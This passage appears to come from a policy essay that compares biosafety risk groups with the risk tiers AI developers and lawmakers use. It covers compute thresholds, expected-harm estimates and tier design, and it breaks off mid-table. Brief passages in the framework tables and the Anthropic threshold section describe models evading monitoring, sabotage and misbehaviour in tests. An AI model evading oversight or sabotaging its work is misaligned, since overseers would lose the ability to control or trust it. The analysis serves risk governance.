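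NIH still uses risk groups to decide who reviews what. Currently, a committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment for any project (NIH, 2026). Under the proposed changes, NIH would review only the first request to lower containment for a particular kind of work with group 3 or 4 microbes. Local committees would handle group 2, and a single committee member could approve work with natural group 2 microbes. Without some kind of list, NIH would have to examine every project to decide which ones needed its review. NIH can cut off funding to an institution that breaks the rules.

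In July 2026 the White House restricted research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) reports that the policy replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists, including some who favour tighter regulation, feared the policy's vague wording would make it less clear which studies the government would support. A policy based on consequences can be clear, but a list of named pathogens leaves less room for vagueness.

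NIH seems undecided about risk groups. It asked the public whether they were still useful as a baseline, particularly for genetically modified microbes. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy in the fall.

The two approaches can work together, and in many places already do. WHO's manual allows national regulators to classify microbes, types of work or both. A list gives everyone the same starting point, which an assessment of the work then corrects. Using both is better than using either alone, provided that people do the assessment.

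### Rating an AI model in use

An AI model's parameters correspond to the microbe. Its tools, how people can access it and who uses it correspond to the procedure, the laboratory and the staff. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, a single rating based on its parameters could be too high when the model is used as a chat assistant that can't run code, or too low when it is used as an agent that can attack real networks.

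A regulator could copy the two steps of biosafety. It would first rate the model by the most dangerous things testers can get it to do with its safeguards off, then rate each major way of using it, taking account of tools, safeguards and users. It should publish the two ratings under different names to avoid the confusion that Anthropic's biosafety-style levels can cause.

The NIH draft also lets a local committee require stricter containment at any time, but the committee needs the agency's permission to lower containment for the most dangerous microbes for the first time. NIH would then publish its decision so that others could rely on it. An AI developer could likewise add safeguards freely, but would need outside approval before claiming that they justified a lower tier. The draft also requires a new review when a change to a project could affect the original assessment. For AI, such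 changes would include connecting a model to a new tool or opening it to many more users.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to users. Laboratory workers don't want to infect themselves, so training them makes accidents less likely. Training a user who wants to cause harm makes that user more dangerous. For AI, who gets access and whether anyone monitors what they do matter more than training.

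Open-weight models are the hardest case. A biosafety committee can approve a small culture and refuse a large one, but nobody can approve or refuse individual uses of a model that is already on thousands of private computers. Such a model therefore needs something closer to a fixed risk group, based on the most dangerous use a capable person could plausibly make of it with available tools.

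## How AI models are sorted today

AI companies and lawmakers don't share a scale for sorting models. Each leading company has written its own levels, mainly for its own models, and lawmakers have added categories that depend mostly on how much computing power a developer used in training. By contrast, the American, European and Chinese lists of microbes use similar groups and agree on most entries, though they differ on anthrax and rabies.

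### Anthropic's thresholds

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic used its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for both models and the protections around them. In 2024, it limited the term to protections. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses the levels only for protections that already exist, because Anthropic found that listing the controls for future levels in advance was too rigid. ASL-3, for example, includes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, looser filters for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft.

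The policy now has four thresholds instead. Anthropic's reports on individual models, known as system cards, call the two for weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
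| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and tell policymakers about the likeliest threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model and give it wide access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how Anthropic monitors it |
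| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, and test more thoroughly for misalignment and weak safeguards |

Unusually, the misalignment threshold depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do. A model could cross it with no change to its parameters if Anthropic gave it more control over the training of its successors. Laboratories following WHO's biosafety manual similarly assess the work they do with a microbe as well as the microbe itself.

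None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so a bank's security team can't tell from the policy's tiers whether a new Claude model is a bigger threat to its network than the last one. Anthropic does test its models for cyber abilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released, and Anthropic responded with filters and restricted access.

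Each threshold also comes with a second, more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. At CB-2, for example, Anthropic recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means stopping most attacks by the most capable states. It says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own, since less careful rivals might overtake it. The company's own plans, which are weaker, are therefore the better guide to what will happen when a Claude model crosses a threshold.

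### A threshold that a company can cross before its model does

The automated research threshold has the most exact definition of the four. Under Anthropic's definition, AI progress has doubled its pace when a developer makes two normal years' gains in one year. For example, suppose a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, which gives a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if the developer makes an 81-fold gain in a single year.

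The doubling counts only if AI, rather than extra staff or chips, could plausibly have caused much of it. The trend must also look likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without that help.

This threshold measures how fast a company is moving, which is odd in a system for rating models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, a health ministry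 that looked up the model's rating would have missed the statement to investors, which was the more important of the two.

Outsiders had already doubted that Anthropic was still below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted most of Anthropic's ratings for the newer model but objected to its rating on this threshold. Anthropic (2026) had warned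 in February that it was getting harder to rule out having crossed an earlier version of the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure reliably, so I don't expect more testing to settle the argument.

Anthropic does not list a pause among its actions for this threshold. In an appendix to the policy, it does commit to delaying development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

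### OpenAI's two sets of levels

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates its models as High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. These safeguards make sense because someone could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could do damage during a test.

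The first Critical rating came this year. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. This notice worked much like a provisional rating. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

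OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model for security researchers, at first only to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. The new model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux operating system and turned 948 of them into working attacks, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model with the same setup.

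These levels may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI also has a second set of levels, which it wrote for regulators. It published them in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The levels are numbered, and Tier 3 is the most dangerous (OpenAI, 2026).

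| | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| Tier 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps novices with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring |
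| Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably tell whether it is evading control |

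OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. It thinks monitoring how people use a model addresses many of these risks better than testing it before release.

A model can be in an upper tier without having shown the ability listed for that tier in the table. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because the company couldn't rule out that it had. This is a sensible precaution, but two models with the same label may have very different evidence behind them. WHO deals with this problem by publishing its confidence next to the risk.

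### Google's alert thresholds and Shanghai's zones

Google DeepMind calls its levels critical capability levels (CCLs). The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set them for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the CBRN level if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds to expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is closer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's to the estimates of expected harm that Caputo and colleagues want, although Google doesn't give a number.

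A model that passes one of Google's alert thresholds might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Of the three American companies, Google most clearly distinguishes a warning to prepare from a finding that a model has reached the critical level.

The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, similarly separates its yellow zone from its red zone, which starts at the level of risk it defines as intolerable. Its risk assessment covers where people will use the model and who might misuse it, as well as what the model can do.

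In the laboratory's 2025 tests, no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models were yellow. Because it tested both American and Chinese models, its scale is the closest to a common one among the developers' schemes. The results are old by AI standards, however, and you can't infer anything about Astra from a model that was green for cyberattacks in mid-2025.

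### What developers have published about their models

The table gives some recent ratings. It covers only the areas named, and a developer may have rated the same model in others.

| Model | Developer | Date | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Below CB-2; below the automated research threshold, with uncertainty; low misalignment risk |
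| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty; low risk from automated research; low misalignment risk |
| Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Above the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, below the critical capability level |

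This table does not rank the models by safety. OpenAI's models have the most alarming label, but that label is for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold. The Claude models might look safer only because Anthropic did not have to assign them a cybersecurity tier.

Fable and Mythos share a row because they are the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. For version 5.1, Anthropic based its ratings on tests of Mythos, which has the looser safeguards. This makes sense for rating the underlying model, but it leaves the public without a rating of the product most people use. Anthropic already gives the two versions different names, so it could easily give them different ratings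 for use.

A "low" rating can also mislead. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.1 as low, having previously called this risk very low. The company had become less certain after incidents in how models behaved during cybersecurity tests. A reader who saw only the new rating could easily feel reassured and miss that it had gone up.

### The same words with different meanings

OpenAI uses "Critical" for its highest level, while Google calls every threshold of this kind a "critical capability level". Google's first such level for CBRN weapons is closer to OpenAI's "High". The headlines "Google model reaches critical level" and "OpenAI model reaches critical level" could therefore describe very different abilities.

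The numbers in these labels are little help in comparing the systems. The 3 in Anthropic's ASL-3 refers to protections, the 3 in OpenAI's Tier 3 refers to an ability, and the 4 in RAND's level 4 refers to security against theft. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to models at CB-1, so a single Claude model can have both a 3 and a 1, and neither number means the same thing at OpenAI.

The same model could be "High" in ability under OpenAI's system and "low" in risk under Anthropic's. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do before the company considers safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes how likely the model is to cause catastrophic harm, given its safeguards and behaviour.

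The consequences of a label can also change while its name stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's "High" label between 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger.

Biological and chemical weapons are the area where the American companies' levels come closest to matching.

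| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI's own levels | OpenAI's levels for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make a known weapon | CB-1 | High | Tier 2 |
| Helping skilled people to develop a new one | CB-2 | Critical | Tier 3 |

Even here, the categories match only roughly. OpenAI measures a model's help with known weapons against its 2021 baseline, while Anthropic suggests measuring help with new weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The two companies also set the upper threshold differently. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make an already regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help, it would meet OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 but not Anthropic's definition of CB-2, because the pathogen isn't new. A model that replaced a rare specialist in designing a new chemical weapon could reach CB-2,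 but whether it reached Tier 3 would depend on how dangerous the weapon was and whether OpenAI counted the user as an expert.

The companies' thresholds for AI research differ more. Google's first level requires AI progress to be "substantially" faster than in the past, while Anthropic requires it to be twice as fast. A 60% increase in speed might meet Google's threshold but would fall well short of Anthropic's.

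Each company wrote its levels to decide when its own staff should add safeguards. The levels can work for that purpose even if nobody else uses them, so these differences don't mean that the companies have been careless. But the levels are much less useful to a health ministry that has to compare four new models in a week.

### Legal categories based on computing power

Lawmakers needed categories they could apply to every developer, including those with no levels of their own. They mostly based these categories on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

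A common rule of thumb for estimating it is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model in the example falls just below this threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, it would take 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and fall just above the threshold, though it probably wouldn't be much more dangerous.

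The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has unusual abilities or very many users. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2026.

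California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It sets a higher compute threshold, at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The law places the heaviest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, uses similar compute and revenue tests and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bills before the US Congress would go further.

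| | Main test | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes |
| California | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes |
| New York | Similar tests of compute and revenue | No, due on 1 January 2027 |

Revenue shows which companies can afford the paperwork. Sorting by revenue spares start-ups, which is a reasonable aim, but a start-up's model is no less dangerous because the company has few customers. A regulator can therefore use the category to decide which firms to watch, but not to judge how dangerous a particular release is.

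### Why lawmakers use compute anyway

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it months before anyone can test the finished model, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. The figure is also hard to dispute. Two experts who count operations from the same records will usually get similar answers, even if they disagree about whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. Training on this scale is expensive, so a compute threshold doesn't affect most small developers.

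Compute is a weak measure of danger, though, and it gets weaker over time. If training methods became three times more efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train this year could be matched in two years by one trained with about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the EU's line. If lawmakers lowered the line to keep up, it would cover more and more models that pose no special danger.

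Training compute is also a poor measure of danger that comes from specialised data, better tools or later fine-tuning. A small model trained on biological data may be more useful to a would-be attacker than a huge model used mostly for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Giving a model better tools adds nothing to its training compute, and fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards adds very little, even in California, where fine-tuning counts toward the total.

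It seems sensible to use compute as a reason to test a model. A smoke detector can't distinguish burnt toast from a house fire, but it is useful because someone goes and looks. A large training run should likewise oblige the developer, and perhaps a government, to examine the model, and the alert tier should depend on what they find. The EU's law leaves room for this, since its presumption can be overturned in either direction.

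### The tiers that the EU asks developers to write

The EU's second layer, a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, comes closer to an alert system. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what a model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A developer may use other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk.

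The Code lets each company define its own tiers. OpenAI uses numbered tiers, and another company can comply with quite different ones. Regulators therefore get several documents with the same headings but can't tell from them whether Tier 2 at one company is worse than Tier 2 at another.

The requirement for an unreached tier is sound, because a scale with nothing above the present model can't be used to warn about the next one. OpenAI may already have this problem. Its description of Astra closely resembles its own Tier 3 for cyberattacks, the top tier in the framework it published in May. If Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI needs a Tier 4. WHO never had this problem with virus variants, because its top category had no upper limit.

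The laws and the companies also define catastrophe differently. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI follows California's law and counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its own Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients would meet only the first threshold.

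### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), compared twelve companies' frameworks with how older dangerous industries manage risk. They used 65 criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it reduces them, and how it governs the whole process.

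The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. The team also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice among the twelve for each criterion would score only 52%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by borrowing from one another.

The scores apply to written documents and don't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The assessment is also a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

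Its main criticisms hold up better today than its scores do. It found that companies generally didn't look systematically for unknown risks, say what level of ability would make them pause development, or put a number on the risk they would accept. Anthropic's current policy still sets no ability level at which the company would pause regardless of what competitors do. OpenAI's framework for regulators gives the size of a severe harm in deaths and dollars, but not the probability of such a harm that the company would tolerate. A company willing to accept a one in a hundred chance of 50 deaths each year could publish the same definition as a company that would stop at one in a million.

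## Defining the tiers: what to measure and where to draw the lines

Developers mostly define their tiers by what a model can do. A tier can also depend on the model's expected harm, or on which harmful outcomes it enables someone to cause. These criteria can put the same model in quite different tiers, for example when it is very capable but only a few vetted people can use it.

| Basis | What someone must measure | How soon they can know | How it fails |
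|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well the model does dangerous tasks with its safeguards off | Before release, often within weeks | Leaves out who would use the ability and what would stop them |
| Expected harm | Capability, plus the number and skill of attackers, the strength of defences and the size of the damage | A rough estimate before release, a better one after months of use | Depends on guesses, especially for rare disasters |
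| Feasible outcomes | Whether a particular kind of person could carry out a whole harmful plan with the model's help | After trials of the plan, or of its hardest steps | Misses plans that nobody thought of |

### What a model can do

Developers agree most on the capability threshold for biology. Six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, use slight variations on one test, according to the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The test is whether a model, compared with other resources, significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat.

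No single experiment can answer that, so the Forum suggests testing the steps that usually stop people, such as finding a workable idea, getting materials and equipment, fixing design problems, and releasing the weapon. Red-teaming by biologists suits the first step, while trials with non-experts better show whether a model can help someone who is stuck. Developers then have to judge all the results together, and it remains unclear which combination of results is enough.

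The main advantage of capability tests is speed. OpenAI, for example, went from a preliminary warning about Astra to a confirmed rating in two weeks.

The main weakness of these thresholds is the word "significantly", which some companies replace with "meaningfully" or "materially". The Forum admits that developers have to use their own judgment about how much help is too much, which makes their results hard to compare. Even with good advice, an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore wants developers to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or stronger safeguards.

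A test also can't show how much more a model could do once the model scores near the top. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated in this way.

### How much harm to expect

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. In its simplest form, that means multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results:

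R = p<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + …

The difficult part is estimating the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into steps and first estimates the probability of each as if nobody had a language model, using historical rates, case studies and expert review. It then estimates them again for attackers who have AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for several kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware attacks on small businesses.

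Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Without AI, criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the expected annual loss is $10 million (1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000). Analysts estimate that a new model will double the number of attempts and raise the success rate to 8%, which would increase the expected loss by $22 million, to $32 million. But if the success rate stays at 5%, the increase will be only $10 million, and the analysts' error about that one rate will have more than doubled their estimate of the loss the model adds.

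Cybersecurity is probably the best place to try this. Caputo and colleagues point out that minor attacks on weak systems will probably come before major ones on strong systems, and that people already report many incidents, so analysts can correct their estimates as they go. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics or loss of control.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes another obstacle, the split of necessary information between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and weak points. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates, and the estimates involve enough guesswork that a low number can look credible. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step of the attack, so that nobody can easily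 manipulate the overall estimate.

Outside review helps too. METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating.

Despite these problems, estimates of expected harm can reflect changes that capability tests miss. In August, according to rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. The danger to the public had been greater than Anthropic thought, but a tier based only on capability would have stayed the same because the models' abilities had not changed.

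### Which outcomes become possible

An outcome-based tier starts with a scenario, such as a small criminal gang shutting down a region's hospitals for a week. Testers then ask whether the model would make this feasible. Caputo and colleagues suggest putting the full scenario in the top tier and partial versions in lower ones. For example, a model that could only get the gang into one poorly defended clinic would belong in a lower tier.

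This basis is the easiest for outsiders to understand. A hospital manager can do more with "a small gang could now shut you down" than with a benchmark score or an expected loss in dollars. But the description has to be specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

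The obvious weakness of scenarios is that the list is never complete. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that even very clever people will fail to imagine some of what an advanced AI could do. This seems right, and is a good reason not to treat a model as safe merely because it couldn't carry out any scenario on the list. It is a weaker reason to abandon scenarios, because capability tests and harm estimates also depend on someone having thought of the danger.

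### Ten expected deaths a year

Suppose that Model A creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, while Model B creates a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that kills 100. The expected harm is the same:

Model A: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year

Model B: 0.1 × 100 = 10 deaths a year

A scheme based only on expected harm would put Models A and B in the same tier, but there are good reasons to rank Model A higher. Ten thousand deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and set off further crises, so the real damage may be more than a hundred times that of Model B's attack. The estimate for Model A is also much harder to check. Model B's attack has about a 65% chance of happening at least once in ten years, while Model A's has only a 1% chance. If the analysts had underestimated Model A's risk by a factor of ten, they might not find out for decades.

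There is also a case for ranking Model B higher if the tiers are meant to rank urgency, because its attack is a hundred times more likely to happen this year.

Regulators in other industries show this choice on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths (N), and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people (F). Each step along either axis is usually a tenfold increase. The regulator draws a line sloping down to the right and treats any risk above it as unacceptable.

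If the regulator cares only about expected deaths and accepts ten a year, the line is F × N = 10, and both models fall on it. A regulator who especially wants to avoid large disasters draws a steeper line, such as F × N<sup>2</sup> = 1,000.

| | Actual yearly chance | Limit if F × N = 10 | Limit if F × N<sup>2</sup> = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (10,000 deaths) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
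| Model B (100 deaths) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

On the steeper line, Model B is still just acceptable, but Model A is a hundred times too risky. The facts about the models haven't changed, only the regulator's attitude to large disasters. The regulator has to state that attitude explicitly to draw the line on the chart.

Existing limits don't settle where the line should go. Koessler and colleagues report two limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter, at 1 in a billion. Model A would fail both. These limits apply to activities with fairly well-known benefits, so a regulator who copied either number for AI would still have to justify it.

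### From a limit on harm to a line on a test

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers eventually to state the risk they will accept as probability times severity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* likewise urges Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

Koessler and colleagues propose setting a capability threshold by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then modelling how the capability leads to harm and working out the level of capability at which the risk exceeds that limit.

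Suppose that in the ransomware example, a regulator will accept at most $15 million a year in added losses, on top of the original $10 million. With 2,000 attempts at $200,000 each, total losses reach $25 million when 6.25% of attacks succeed. Testers need a set of tasks that shows whether a model would push the success rate that high. If their prediction could be wrong by a percentage point either way, the line should be at 5.25%. Caputo and colleagues call this margin a safety buffer and want larger ones in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more damage.

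Where the numbers aren't good enough for quantitative tiers, Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios, and capability tiers only as a last resort. Koessler and colleagues think that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until estimates of risk improve. Capability thresholds look more workable for an alert system, which has to rate a model within days of its release. Experts can debate attackers and damage beforehand, so testers only have to find out whether the model crosses a threshold. The experts would still need to recalculate the thresholds when defences or attackers change, since one that was right last year may now be too high.

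### One tier or several

A model may be dangerous in one area and harmless in another, so a scheme needs a rule for combining ratings across areas. The next example uses two more imaginary models, each rated from 1 to 4 in three areas.

| | Cyberattacks | Biology | Loss of control | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Model C is worse if the highest rating decides, and Model D is worse if the ratings are added up.

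*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) grades an AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then sets the tier by the highest grade. This rule is simple and hard to game, since a company can't get a powerful model into a low tier by calling it educational. But a model that narrowly misses the top tier on every criterion gets the same overall rating as one that narrowly misses it on only one.

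Adding up tier numbers makes little sense, because the step from 3 to 4 may be far bigger than the step from 1 to 2. Expected harm can be added up across dangers, since a death counts the same whatever caused it. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar approach to rocket launches. The US aviation regulator used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), but later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with risks of 80, 5 and 5 in a million has the same total risk as one with 30 for each. The old rule would reject the first launch and allow the second, while the new rule would allow both.

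Adding risks together also allows a low risk in one area to offset a high risk in another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes an established principle under which a company may accept a greater risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The paper treats it as unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI model unacceptable. For a public alert, it probably should, because a model's excellent biology safeguards don't help a bank facing a wave of cyberattacks.

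The third option is to publish a profile with a separate rating for each area, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. This loses the least information, but it gives a busy reader four or five ratings to check. The best compromise is probably to publish the whole profile with the highest rating as the headline, always naming the area. "Tier 3 for cyberattacks" is barely longer than "Tier 3", and the health ministry can see from it that the bank has more to do than the ministry does.

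### How many tiers

A single threshold gives two tiers, which is enough to decide whether a release goes ahead. Many industries use two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable. If the risk falls between the two, the company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If the risk is below the lower one, the company can proceed. Caputo and colleagues give an example with four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable.

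The accuracy of the tests limits how many tiers are useful, even though more tiers look more precise. Suppose a test gives scores from 0 to 100 that can be wrong by 5 points either way. With three evenly spaced boundaries, an error could change the tier across 30% of the scale, and with nine, across 90%. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

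A good rule is that each boundary should change what at least one person does. Toh and Jain's three tiers pass this test. Anyone may use a model in the lowest tier anonymously and download it. The middle tier brings in registration and records of use, which get stricter as the model's abilities increase. In the top tier, only vetted organisations get access, and nobody can download the model. An alert scale for cyberattacks might have four tiers:

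| Tier | Developer | Government | Bank's security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitors use | No special action | No special action |
| 2 | Shares its test results | Runs its own tests | Checks its defences against the new ability |
| 3 | Limits access to vetted users | Warns the industries at risk | Brings forward urgent repairs and adds staff |
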